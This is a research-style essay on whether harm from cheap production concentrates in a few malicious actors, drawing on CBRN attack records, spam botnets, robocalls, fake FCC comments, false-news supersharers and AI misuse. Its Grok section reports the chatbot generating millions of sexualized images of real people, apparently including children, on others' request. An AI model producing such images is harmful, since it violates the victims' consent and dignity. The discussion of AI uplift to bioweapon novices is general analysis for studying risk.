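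Even a survey that asked directly about mass murder would give the wrong answer. People with such plans would lie, and others would answer carelessly or as a joke. For a rare trait, the false "yes" answers from this second group far outnumber the true ones. Suppose that one person in a million would commit mass murder if it were easy, and that a survey reaches a million people. If 1% of them answer carelessly or as a joke, and half of those answer "yes", the survey will record 5,000 false "yes" answers and about one true one. Even if only one respondent in 10,000 gives a false "yes", the result will be about a hundred times too high. A bigger sample doesn't help, because the number of false answers grows with it. False "no" answers can't cancel out the error either, because they can come only from the very few people who would commit mass murder.

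Other researchers start from people who have said they want to destroy humanity, or have tried to. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, sorts historical examples into categories. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, describe three kinds of belief that might lead a group to try to destroy humanity. The first is that a corrupt world has to end before a better one can begin. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 13 people with the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, hoped to start an apocalyptic war. The second is that the rest of nature must be saved from humans. RISE, a radical environmental group, planned to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small number of its own revolutionaries. The third is that ending all human life would be a kindness because it would end suffering, but Kallenborn and Ackerman know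 of no violent group that has openly adopted this belief.

These cases show that some people have the motive, but not how common it is. Knutsson objected that one list of people who had expressed such urges would leave out anyone who felt the same way and kept quiet. Such a list could just as easily overcount, because many people who say they would press the button probably wouldn't.

The chance that someone commits the worst act may not be fixed. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković warns against treating the apocalyptic residual as a set list of people. He proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of this group, both through what repressive states do to people and through the ideologies themselves. This would complicate Bostrom's main remedy, much closer surveillance and policing, because a state that took it too far might create more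 attackers as well as stop more. Ćirković's main illustration comes from a novel, though, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### What the attack records contain

Records of actual attacks avoid the problem of false confessions. *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) introduced a database of 517 events from 1990 to 2017 involving terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) describes what appears to be its successor, which runs to 2024 and has 593 events. Of these, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks, and the rest were plots that never got that far. At least 546 people died over the 35 years, and only 65 of the attacks are known to have killed anybody. Biological agents were involved in 28 attacks. Every such attack since 2011 has involved a toxin, which poisons its victims but can't spread from person to person.

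A separate count, *Terrorism-Related Chemical, Biological, Radiation, and Nuclear Attacks*, found 390 attacks and 930 deaths in the Global Terrorism Database from 1970 to 2018. Chemicals caused 99% of the deaths. The totals differ because the two databases cover different years and have different inclusion rules, but neither records a biological attack that killed large numbers of people.

Binder's 284 attacks come to about eight a year, or roughly one a year for every billion people. Individuals acting alone account for 14% of the events. If their share of the attacks was similar, only about one person a year worldwide attempted such an attack alone for ideological reasons, far fewer than Bostrom's figure might suggest.

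The rate can't be read as *p*, however, because these people used weapons that are hard to make and use, and most of them weren't trying to end civilization. Others with the same anger may have bought a gun, or done nothing. Binder found 32 plots that the plotters abandoned, 12 of which led to a conventional plot instead. In 2016, for instance, a couple living in the UK dropped a plan to use ricin and turned to making a bomb. If some attackers give up on unusual weapons because they are difficult, some who now choose bombs might well switch to a virus if it became easier to make than a bomb.

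### Motive without skill

The main objection to the near-certainty argument is that people who want to commit the worst act usually lack the skill, patience or allies to do it. Binder reports that the vast majority of ideologically motivated offenders had little technical ability or experience, including those who successfully mounted an attack.

Kallenborn and Ackerman also argue that someone who wants everyone dead would struggle to find allies. A lone person can have any reason for wanting this, including a delusion that nobody else shares, but harm on that scale is much harder for one person to cause than for several. A group usually needs a shared belief, and very few ideologies call for everyone to die. Each new recruit might also go to the police.

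A catastrophe requires the same person or group to have both motive and skill. Suppose that among a billion people, 100 (one in ten million) have the motive and 100,000 (one in 10,000) have the skill. If the two are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.01. If people with the motive are only a tenth as likely as others to have the skill, perhaps because whatever makes them hate everyone also makes it hard to finish a degree, the number drops to 0.001. Motive could also make skill more likely. Sotos describes someone who learns the skill solely to end civilization, and in his model one such person is enough to make the outcome certain.

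Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, model a biological attack as a chain of steps that must all succeed. An attacker's chance of success at each step rises along an S-shaped curve as the attacker's power increases. Power is distributed among attackers by a power law, so weak attackers vastly outnumber strong ones, but a powerful attacker would probably be behind any attack that happened. As the number of steps falls, however, weak attackers can quickly overtake strong ones as the most likely source.

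Invented figures show why. Suppose a million amateurs each have a 10% chance of getting through any one step, a thousand trained biologists have a 50% chance, and ten state programmes have a 90% chance. If they all tried once, the expected number of successes would be as follows.

| Steps in the chain | Amateurs | Trained biologists | State programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.01 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| 6 | 1 | 16 | 5.3 |
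| 4 | 100 | 63 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 250 | 8.1 |

Amateurs account for nearly all the successes when the chain has two steps, but very few when it has eight. Whether the strong or the weak are the main danger in the model therefore depends on the number of steps. Montague (2023) takes Sandberg and Nelson to mean that weak actors, as a class, make up most of the danger, but in their model that is true only when the chain is short.

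Nelson herself seems worried that people now pay too much attention to loners. In an article quoted in Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, she and Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, complain that AI companies and the researchers around them focus on a lone terrorist with a virus and neglect states and organized groups. The model supports their view for a weapon that takes many difficult steps.

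### What cheap expertise would change

The usual reply is that weak attackers will become more capable. *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, part of a series arguing that leading estimates of existential risk are too high, quotes the philosopher Toby Ord making this case. He says that as technology spreads, the pool of people who could use it grows thousands or millions of times larger, which raises the chance that it includes one of the very few who want a worldwide catastrophe.

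Kallenborn and Ackerman call this process deskilling. In 2017 Tonix, a fairly small company, synthesized horsepox, a virus that is harmless to humans but belongs to the same family as smallpox. Every year hundreds of student teams, some from high schools, enter a genetic engineering competition, and the winning work would have required experienced staff and an advanced laboratory several years earlier. Even so, Kallenborn and Ackerman judge it extremely unlikely that terrorists will cause harm on an existential scale in the near to medium term.

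When a task takes many steps, modest help at each one can have a huge effect because the gains multiply. If a tutor raised the amateurs' chance of success at each of eight steps from 10% to 30%, their expected successes would rise from 0.01 to 66, an increase of more than 6,000 times. Trials are needed to find out whether AI models help novices anything like that much.

But the help has to reach every step. According to Sandberg and Nelson, when the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits the chance of success most. If an amateur has a one-in-a-million chance of obtaining some material, then even with perfect help on the other seven steps, a million amateurs would average one success between them. Montague relies on a similar bottleneck when he argues that a biological agent capable of very great harm would still take a research programme with a large and recognizable footprint.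 He concludes that the best defence is intelligence work that looks for such programmes.

Easier access to expertise would also make people with the motive less likely to lack the skill. In the example of a billion people, the expected number with both motive and skill was only 0.01. If a tool gave the skill to one person in ten, including one in ten of those with the motive, the expected number would rise to ten, and the chance that at least one person had both would rise from 1% to over 99.99%. The need for allies would probably also become less of an obstacle if software could do their work.

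For attacks on a smaller scale, lack of skill already protects people less than the objection implies. Binder's records include 12 individuals who each killed at least five people with such materials, 203 in total. All had criminal rather than ideological motives, and only one is known to have had an advanced education. Some of the largest casualty counts in his records of ordinary crime came from offenders who didn't know or didn't care what their chemicals would do. But 203 deaths are far short of the devastation Bostrom has in mind, and nothing in the records suggests that people like this could have caused much greater harm.

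### Whether individuals are getting more dangerous

The whole argument depends on small groups becoming able to do more and more damage, and the economist Robin Hanson doubts that trend. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a blog post about Bostrom's paper, Hanson (2018) notes that many people claim it for guns, bombs, germs or hacking, but says he had yet to see anyone produce a data series that showed it for any of them.

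Hanson quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who said in 2012 that one person working alone can't kill more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Sandberg, co-author of the risk-chain model, who plotted an index of weapon lethality and found that it rose at an accelerating rate up to the hydrogen bomb. Per dollar, however, nuclear weapons were about as lethal as the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large teams to support them. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

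Kelly's claim is probably too strong. Schneier mentions an airline pilot who deliberately crashed a Boeing 767 into the Atlantic in 1999, and few people in the ancient world could have killed so many at once, except perhaps by setting fire to a crowded wooden town. But attack records give Hanson's broader point a good deal of support. Binder finds that ideological attacks and plots with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials have generally declined since about 2000, with no more than ten in any year since 2017. Biotechnology became much cheaper over the same period, so attacks and plots should have increased if access were all that mattered.

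Hanson also suspects that unlikely but extreme scenarios make bad policy, just as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. Bostrom's scenarios support the case for stronger government, but someone else could invent equally extreme ones in which a strong government causes the disaster, and there is no good way to weigh the two against each other. This seems a fair criticism of using easy nukes to justify any particular policy. It applies less to the at-least-one formula, which holds whatever anyone concludes about surveillance.

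The lack of a trend may not be very reassuring if the danger would come from a discovery that nobody has made yet. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's weapons well, was sure that the atomic bomb would never go off. A chart of explosions up to 1944 would have given him no reason to change his mind. Nielsen also argues that easy methods of mass destruction could exist even though nobody has stumbled on one, because people try only a tiny fraction of the possibilities by chance, while someone who understands the science can search for the dangerous ones.

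Nielsen calls such methods "recipes for ruin". His Friendly World Hypothesis, a rival to Bostrom's view, is that technology is extremely unlikely ever to make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if policing and government remain as limited as they are now. Nobody knows which view is right, and counting malicious people won't settle the question.

The answer depends on people's defences as well as the laws of nature. Nielsen points out that whether a germ can cause a pandemic depends partly on how well people's immune systems can already fight it. Sotos likewise treats *E* as a balance between attack and defence, so a vaccine can reduce the number of people able to cause a catastrophe without changing anybody's motives. He adds that the vaccine must also reach people in time. Unless they have it beforehand, somebody has to detect the attack, identify the germ, and develop, test,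 make and distribute perhaps billions of doses before the disease takes hold.

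## Spam, robocalls and fake public comments before generative AI

Long before generative AI, spammers, phone scammers and political campaigners could easily send unwanted messages to millions of people for almost nothing, and researchers and investigators counted much of what they sent. Researchers can use those counts to test the concentration claim, that a few people produce most of the harmful items. Attack records can't show how many people would commit mass murder if it were easy, because it never has been.

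### Eighteen million fake comments

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone and internet services, was preparing to repeal its "net neutrality" rules. These barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites and from charging companies more for faster speeds. US agencies must consider public comments when they write regulations, and the FCC received more than 22 million, a record. In 2021 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, reported that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

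A 19-year-old college student used software to submit 7.7 million of the fake comments under false names, all supporting the rules, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). Broadband for America, a coalition of internet providers and trade groups that opposed the rules, paid $4.2 million for another 8.5 million, or about 50 cents each. Investigators could not trace a further 1.6 million comments supporting the rules, many of which gave addresses outside the US, as Arbel reported in *New York Attorney General* (2021).

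That leaves a little over four million genuine comments. The student's fakes outnumbered them by nearly two to one, and the industry's by about two to one. Together they made up nine in ten of the fakes. The student's comments are a clear example of the scale effect, because filing 7.7 million by hand, at ten seconds each, would have taken more than ten years of full-time work.

The industry campaign is a less clear example. Broadband for America hired six "lead generators", companies that collect people's contact details for marketers, to recruit real supporters with prizes such as gift cards. Instead, the lead generators made up comments and signed them with names and addresses they already had. One company used stolen data posted online. Persuading a real person probably cost fifty cents, while copying a name from a list costs almost nothing, so the people who faked the comments may not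 have cared about net neutrality. James's office found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, and concluded that they had not broken New York law.

The FCC went ahead with the repeal, though it is hard to say whether the fake comments influenced it. According to internal documents, the industry wanted to give the agency's chairman "volume and intellectual cover", but the fakes were nearly balanced, with 8.5 million for repeal and 9.3 million against. The fakes more clearly damaged the docket, because nobody could count the comments any more to find out what the public wanted.

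Nothing stopped the mass submission of fake comments while it was under way. In 2021 three of the lead generators agreed to change their practices and pay $4.4 million, slightly more than the whole industry campaign had cost. Some of the campaign's lead generators had also sent over a million comments and messages in other government proceedings. James's office recommended technical barriers to automated bulk submissions and stronger laws against deceptive comments. The technical barriers would hardly affect someone who wants to send one comment, but they would have seriously hindered the student.

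### What spam costs and what it earns

Spam is a better test than the docket because it went on for years and people repeatedly tried to stop it. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year. Spammers and the merchants who advertised through them took in only about $200 million a year worldwide, so they cost other people roughly $100 for every dollar they received.

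Spammers sent about 100 billion emails a day, according to Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam*, a summary by the editor of the journal that published the estimate. Its figures imply that a million spam emails earned spammers about $5.50 and cost Americans about $550. Sending a million must have cost less than $5.50 on average, or spammers as a whole would have lost money.

Spam is so cheap to send that a spammer can afford to fail almost every time. In one study, researchers altered 345 million drug advertisements sent through a botnet, a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely. Blacklists blocked about three-quarters of the emails. The other 82 million led to 28 attempted purchases, or one for every 12 million emails sent.

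Filters did the most to protect ordinary people, since the overwhelming majority of spam never even reached a junk folder. But they gave spammers little reason to send less. Emails are nearly free, so a spammer can make up for a filter that blocks three-quarters of them by sending four times as many. Spammers also found cheap ways around other defences. When email providers required people to read distorted letters to open an account, spammers paid workers to read them, and the advertised price fell from nearly $10 per thousand in 2007 to $1 in 2009. At Yahoo, 63% of the "not spam" votes submitted to the filter came from users who had never marked anything as spam, which suggests that many of those accounts belonged to spammers.

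### Shutting down a single source

If a few sources send most spam, shutting one down should visibly reduce the world total. On 11 November 2008, two internet carriers cut off McColo, a Californian hosting company, after seeing the results of a *Washington Post* investigation into its customers. Botnets controlled from McColo's servers sent more than 75% of the world's daily spam, according to *Spam levels recover* (Martin, 2009). Spam fell immediately. Estimates of the drop ranged from 5% to 90%, probably because some observers counted only emails that got past their blocklists. Spamhaus, which publishes blocklists, counted attempted deliveries and saw a fall of about 60%.

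Clayton's *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (2009) examined email arriving at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. The amount of spam varied hugely from day to day before the shutdown, which Clayton reads as a sign of a small number of major senders, and was much steadier afterwards. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (DiBenedetto, Massey and colleagues, 2009) found that spam fell in 87% of the regions that sent it.

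Within two weeks, however, spam was rising again, and after four months it was back to its old level. The people who ran the botnets were still free and apparently wanted to send as much as ever. When McColo got a connection through another carrier for a few hours, its botnets started sending again. Google's researchers thought that spammers were also becoming more careful, either building sturdier botnets that sent less or running them below full capacity to avoid attention. The risk of another shutdown now limited those spammers' output, even though sending still cost almost nothing.

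In March 2011 Microsoft and its partners used court orders to seize the computers that controlled Rustock, a botnet of more than a million infected machines. Worldwide spam fell by a third in two days, according to Symantec's *MessageLabs Intelligence identified that global spam volumes fell by 33.6%* (2011). By the end of the month another botnet, Bagle, was sending the most spam, but this time the total did not return to its earlier level. CircleID's *Spam Levels Still Lower a Year After Rustock* (2012) reports that the security company Commtouch counted 150 billion spam emails a day just before the seizure and 94 billion a day in early 2012, a fall of 37%. The totals are uncertain, because Symantec counted only about 52 billion a day before the seizure, according to eWeek's *Spam Volumes Dip Slightly as Bagle Botnet Fills Rustock Shoes* (2011).

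The outcomes may have differed because McColo's customers lost only their connection, while Rustock's operators lost their control computers. The loss of Rustock can't alone explain the decline in spam, however. Monthly volume fell from highs of six trillion emails to just under one trillion by January 2013, according to Krebs on Security, and Rustock had sent less than a third of all botnet spam.

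The shutdowns are strong evidence that a few botnets delivered much of the world's spam, but weaker evidence about how many people were behind it. Rao and Reiley describe a business that began with independent spammers running their own online shops and later split into specialists, with merchants supplying the goods, advertisers promoting them and botnets delivering the emails. A single botnet could therefore send spam for many people. Delivery became concentrated as the industry matured, but many people may still have wanted spam sent.

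This division of labour also created weak points. Rao and Reiley suggest putting pressure on the relatively few financial institutions that process payments for goods sold through spam. Spammers can easily replace a blocked email address, but a merchant who can't take card payments has little reason to hire them. Their proposal also fits Herley's argument that getting the money out is often the hard part of online crime.

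### Five billion calls about car warranties

In three months of 2021, a network of companies made 5,187,677,000 recorded calls to about 550 million American phone numbers, according to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2023). That is about 58 million calls a day, and about nine calls to each number over the three months. The recording offered to extend the listener's car warranty, but the companies were seeking buyers for new service contracts. To make the calls look local, the network displayed more than a million different caller ID numbers, chosen to match each recipient's area code.

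The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2022) identifies only eight people who actively ran the operation. Three were principals, and the other five, apparently friends or assistants of one of the three, managed accounts and daily operations. The total comes to about 650 million calls for each of the eight. There were also "straw directors" whose names appeared on company papers but who seem to have done nothing else. Software made the calls, and other people were needed only to talk to the small fraction of listeners who pressed 1 and were put through to a live operator, then to a salesperson at a client company.

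Legal penalties against the leaders did very little. When the operation began, in or before July 2018, two of its three principals were already under lifetime bans on telemarketing, one since 2013 and the other since 2017. The FCC fined the companies almost $300 million, the largest fine in its history, or less than six cents a call. The companies had neither paid nor replied when the agency first proposed the fine. The FCC can't collect such a fine itself and has to refer the case to the Department of Justice, a limit its chairwoman complained about in the *Statement of Chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel* (2023).

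Blocking the calls was far more effective. In July 2022 the FCC told American phone companies to stop carrying the network's calls. Robokiller, a company that monitors robocalls, counted nearly a billion car-warranty calls in June 2022 and fewer than seven million three months later.

The fall in car-warranty calls appears to show that one small group was responsible for nearly all of them. But some of the fall may have come from other callers who used the same script and stopped because the FCC was watching, or switched to a different script. The figures also cover only car-warranty calls, and in the week it issued the fine, the FCC was already warning phone companies about another source of illegal calls. Still, if thousands of independent callers had been responsible, the calls would probably not have disappeared so quickly.

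The operation also needed accomplices who were easier to find than its leaders. At least eight phone service providers carried its calls, and one promised it "unlimited capacity". Each additional call cost almost nothing only while these providers cooperated.

### Supersharers of false news

The student, the spammers and the robocallers all had tools that ordinary people did not. On social media, by contrast, any user can share an article with a click or two. If production cost were the main reason most people produce little, output there should be fairly even across users.

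A 2019 study by Nir Grinberg and colleagues found that a tiny group of users, whom they called "supersharers", spread most of the false news on Twitter during the 2016 US election. One of the researchers, Kenny Joseph, suspected that some supersharers used automation tools, according to the University at Buffalo's *On Twitter, ‘supersharers’ spread majority of fake news* (2019).

In *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024) investigated who these people were during the 2020 election, using a panel of 664,391 Twitter users matched to US voter records. They counted a link as fake news if it led to a site that poses as a news outlet but lacks the editorial checks of one. Just 2,107 people, or 0.3% of the panel, posted 80% of these links. That corresponds to a Pareto exponent of about 1.04, which means an even heavier tail than the exponent of 1.1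 in the earlier example. Genuine political news was also concentrated, but less so, with 1.7% of the panel posting 80% of it.

Baribi-Bartov and colleagues estimated that at most 7.1% of the supersharers were bots. The rest posted at the same times of day as other people, with similar gaps between posts, and were no more likely to use apps that support automation. Three-quarters of their tweets were retweets, compared with a third for the panel as a whole. The simplest explanation is that they retweeted manually. They were 58 years old on average, and 59% were women.

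The average supersharer posted only 2.8 links to fake news a day, which almost anyone with a phone could do, while the average panel member posted 0.01. Time and skill can't explain the difference, so it must come from how much people want to share such links. This is probably the best direct evidence that appetite can be heavy-tailed, which must be true for cheap production to concentrate harm in the output model.

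The finding has two limitations. Matching accounts to voter records leaves out most accounts that have no real person behind them, and studies without that filter find more automation. *Bots and Misinformation Spread on Social Media* cites one in which 33% of the top sharers of material from low-credibility sources were likely bots. The degree of concentration also depends on who is counted. *Investigating Italian disinformation spreading on Twitter* counted only people who had shared at least one disinformation article before the 2019 European elections, and the most active 20% of them posted more than 90% of the tweets. The American figure, 0.3% posting 80%, is more extreme partly because it counts the whole panel, most of whom shared little or no fake news.

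It's also unclear whether the supersharers were malicious. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues don't know whether they meant to mislead anyone, saw themselves as activists or simply believed what they shared. 5.2% of the panel followed at least one supersharer, and supersharers supplied about a quarter of the fake news available to their average follower. Someone who believes a false story can do as much damage by sharing it as someone who knows it's false. But the distinction matters for the claim about the most malicious few, because the heaviest sharers here may just be the most enthusiastic.

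Twitter's attempts to remove fake accounts missed many supersharers, possibly because their accounts were genuine. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues think a limit on retweets could work much better. The average supersharer posted about 16 links to political news a day, compared with 0.3 for the average panel member, so a limit of, say, five a day would affect almost no one else. A limit also would not require changing the supersharers' minds, which may not be possible.

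### Harms that need skill

Anybody can file a public comment, make a phone call or share an article, and the heavy producers in these records differed only in how often they did it. Some specialists needed real skill, such as whoever infected a million computers to build the Rustock botnet. But a merchant who wanted to advertise pills could pay to use a botnet that somebody else had built.

That arrangement works when the hard part has to be done only once and the result can be sold, but it works less well when every attempt takes skill, as growing a dangerous virus does. The spam advertisers could accept one sale per 12 million emails because the failures cost them almost nothing. Someone making one laboratory attempt a week at the same success rate would wait, on average, more than 200,000 years for a success. Each failure would also use up materials and might attract the attention of a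 supplier or the police.

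## Who misuses deployed AI tools

Faking a nude photograph of a real person used to take skill too. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) says earlier face-swapping software was so technical that only a few people could make sexual images with it, mostly of famous women. AI image models have since removed most of the work. If easier production mainly helps committed offenders, they should now make a larger share of these images than before, but if it mainly draws in new people, most images should come from users who make one or two. The biggest test so far began in the last week of 2025, when users of the social media platform X found they could undress a stranger in a photo by typing a sentence.

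### The Grok images

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which owned X at the time. Anyone on X could mention Grok in a reply, and it would answer in the same thread. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) lists four steps that making and sharing a fake image of someone used to require: finding a tool, finding a photograph of the target, generating the fake in private and posting it somewhere. On X, a single reply replaced all four steps, often under the victim's own post. Kapoor and Narayanan see distribution as the real limit on most content that is easy to produce, but here distribution took no extra effort.

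The Quint's *Grok put her in a bikini* traces part of the trend to 27 December, when one user in South East Asia repeatedly asked Grok to shrink the clothing in pictures other people had posted. On 29 December, according to The Independent, X presented users with a feature for altering real photographs, and by the next day Grok had received hundreds of requests to shrink clothing. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, *New York Times*, 2026) reports that Grok then posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, about 14 times the 311,762 it had posted in the nine days before.

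The time and money needed to edit a photograph hardly changed between 30 December and 1 January, but far more people had heard of the feature by then, and the platform's owner was treating it as a joke. Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026) describes Musk answering bikini edits of famous people with laughing emojis. The output model includes shame in an item's production cost, so it can account for a surge like this only if shame fell or many people hadn't known what Grok could do. The new feature and Musk's post came only two days apart, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

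### How many of the images were sexual

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning non-profit, randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. It classed an image as sexualized if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 images, or 65% of the sample, met this definition, which scales up to about 3 million images in 11 days. The sample also included 101 sexualized images of children, which scales up to about 23,000. The sampling error on the 65% is less than one percentage point. The estimate for children is much less precise, with a sampling range of about 19,000 to 28,000, because it rests on only 101 images.

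The *New York Times* analysed 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January. One AI model identified the images that contained women, another classified those as sexual or not, and reporters checked a selection by hand. The newspaper estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women. The samples are too large for chance to explain the gap between this figure and CCDH's 65%. The newspaper counted only women and aimed for a conservative figure, while CCDH also included men and children.

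Neither figure measures abuse directly. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, CCDH did not examine the prompts or original photographs, or try to determine consent. The 3 million images could therefore include one that a woman requested by asking Grok to restyle her own beach photograph. Such cases were probably rare. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the European non-profit AI Forensics, found that 97.5% of the people who mentioned Grok in a reply were replying to somebody else's post. In Fontana and colleagues' later sample, only 57 of 1,526 requests for sexualized images came from users who presented themselves as the person in the picture.

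### What the restrictions changed

X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers on 8 or 9 January, and on 14 January announced that Grok's account would no longer put real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues report that the number of images fell significantly after the paywall. After the second change, Grok largely ignored requests to put people in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Neither restriction covered Grok's own app or website. *Grok'd*, a rapid analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience, found that anyone could still make such images on the website without logging in.

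Fontana and colleagues collected about two million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March. They could analyse 50,041 in which Grok had made an image, and confirmed that 1,526 of these (3%) contained sexualized images that a user had explicitly asked for. Comparing this 3% with CCDH's 65% would exaggerate the fall, because CCDH counted any revealing image, whatever the user had asked for. Even so, public image generation seems to have fallen a great deal. Bouchaud found that at least a quarter of the posts mentioning Grok in late December asked for an image, while only 2.5% of the conversations that Fontana and colleagues collected contained an image made by Grok.

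A subscription is a fixed cost, so it deters somebody who wants one picture for a laugh more than somebody who wants a thousand. A steep fall in images after the paywall therefore suggests that casual users had been making many of them. But the paywall may also have deterred heavy users. CIR points out that paying users are easier to identify and have more trouble returning with a new account after a ban.

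Some of the misuse probably moved to the app and website, where nobody outside the company can count it. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit images still on the Grok platform. An EU ban on AI tools that digitally undress people took effect at the start of December 2026. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, doubts that Europe needed a new rule more than it needed to enforce its existing ones. The European Commission had still not resolved its investigation of X under the older rules.

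### Requests per account

Bouchaud's sample is the best evidence on how many people took part early in the surge. It contains 20,000 images that Grok made between 25 December and 1 January, 53% of which showed people in minimal clothing. About 8,500 users requested the 20,000 images, an average of 2.4 each. Since every user requested at least one, the busiest 1% requested at most 58% of the sample, and their real share was probably much lower.

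Someone who typed a request every minute for eight hours a day would have made about 5,300 images in 11 days, so about 570 people could in principle have made all 3 million. Bouchaud's count makes that very unlikely for the days it covers, because it includes 8,500 names, which so small a group could not have supplied.

But the sample understates repeat use, because Grok probably made at least ten times as many images that week as Bouchaud collected. A person who requested ten images would appear in the sample only about once. The count also includes users who asked for any kind of image, even a harmless one.

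CIR looked at a single hour on 7 January and found 1,641 requests for abusive images. Its analysts write that prolific posters were responsible for "substantive proportions of the abuse", without giving a percentage. They searched by keyword, which over-represents people who used the standard phrases. More than half of the requests used similar wording, which could mean that a few accounts were pasting the same line repeatedly or that many people were copying each other.

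Fontana and colleagues provide the most useful count, because they matched each confirmed case to the user who asked for it.

| Users | Number of users | Sexualized images requested | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request each | 669 | 669 | 44% |
| Two or more, outside the top nine | 161 | 548 | 36% |
| The nine most active | 9 | 309 | 20% |

The nine most active users made about 34 requests each, while the typical offender made one. Despite that skew, the figures don't fit the claim that ordinary users hardly matter. If X had banned those nine people in advance, four-fifths of the images would still have appeared, and banning all 170 repeat users would have left 44%. False news on Twitter was much more concentrated, with 0.3% of the panel posting 80% of the links. The 170 repeat users were 0.85% of everyone who asked Grok for an image and accounted for 56% of the sexualized ones.

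These shares could be wrong in either direction. Some of the 669 people with one request probably made others that the sample missed, so the true concentration may be higher. But Fontana and colleagues collected their data after the paywall had gone up, and if it kept out mostly casual users, the January images came from an even broader group. The Grok data are the strongest evidence for the entry effect and against the claim that near-zero production cost leaves a few users responsible for most of the harm. Some users did make far more requests than others, but nothing suggests that they made enough to outweigh everyone else's.

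### Makers and requesters on 4chan

Sexual deepfakes also circulate on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Users post a photograph and ask for a fake, and people known as "wizards", who have the right software, choose which requests to fulfil. Cui and colleagues followed one section of the board for 41 days in early 2026 and identified 24,105 fake sexual images and videos. The 61 makers who used a name and had posted at least five items accounted for 21% of the total. The ten busiest made about 14% of all items, and the most active one made 780.

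Those shares are minimums. About 91% of posts on the board were anonymous, so the remaining 79% of the fakes could have come from thousands of people or from a few dozen. A named maker could also have posted anonymously at other times.

The few makers also mattered beyond the fakes they made themselves. Requests peaked when the busiest maker opened a new thread, and 17 of the 61 taught others how to make fakes. Some told requesters they were more likely to choose a woman if the request included her name and how the requester knew her. Removing such people might therefore prevent much more than a fifth of the harm, at least until somebody replaced them. A few skilled people on 4chan served a larger demand, as the botnet operators did for spam merchants.

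Cui and colleagues counted 16,876 requests on a 4chan board, three-quarters of them for images of people who weren't celebrities. They could match only 23% to a response, although their face-matching software probably missed some. Most requesters apparently had the motive and a photograph but not the skill, so they had to hope that a "wizard", a user who could make the images, would pick their request. Grok users could make the images without a wizard. CCDH's estimate for X works out at roughly 270,000 sexualized images a day, compared with about 410 requests a day on the board. X is far bigger than one section of 4chan, so skill can't explain the whole difference, but a large increase is what the ability claim predicts when a tool gives a skill to everyone at once.

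Offenders also seem to be targeting a wider range of people. Non-celebrities made up 56% of the targets on 4chan, compared with under 5% in earlier research. Part of that difference comes from where researchers looked, because MrDeepFakes, the focus of much of the earlier work, allowed only celebrities. But the technology has also changed. Training a model on a particular person took about 20 clear photographs, which usually meant someone famous. Newer methods need just one, which an offender can find for almost any classmate or colleague.

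### AI music and limits on uploads

The French music streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, but they make up only 1–3% of listening, according to 송 (2026) on the Korean news site Wikitree. In July, these tracks exceeded half of daily uploads for the first time, as Belfiore (2026) reported in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour*. Deezer announced at the same time that it would delete tracks linked to fraud or unplayed for months.

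Up to 85% of plays of AI tracks on Deezer in 2025 were fraudulent, according to the company's own announcement, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). Fraudsters upload tracks and use software to play them, collecting royalties that would otherwise go to other musicians. If the 2025 rate still holds, genuine plays of AI tracks could be as little as 0.15–0.45% of all listening on Deezer.

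This supports part of the claim, since a typical uploader whose song nobody plays does almost no harm, while the fraudsters take money. However, their motive is profit, not malice, and figures for tracks and plays don't show how many people are behind the fraud. Listening is also low partly because Deezer has kept more than 42 million AI tracks out of its recommendations. Even so, AI music reaches many people in small amounts. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports from the company's internal data that 57% of people have AI-generated music in their playlists, although 74% of streaming users think they have none.

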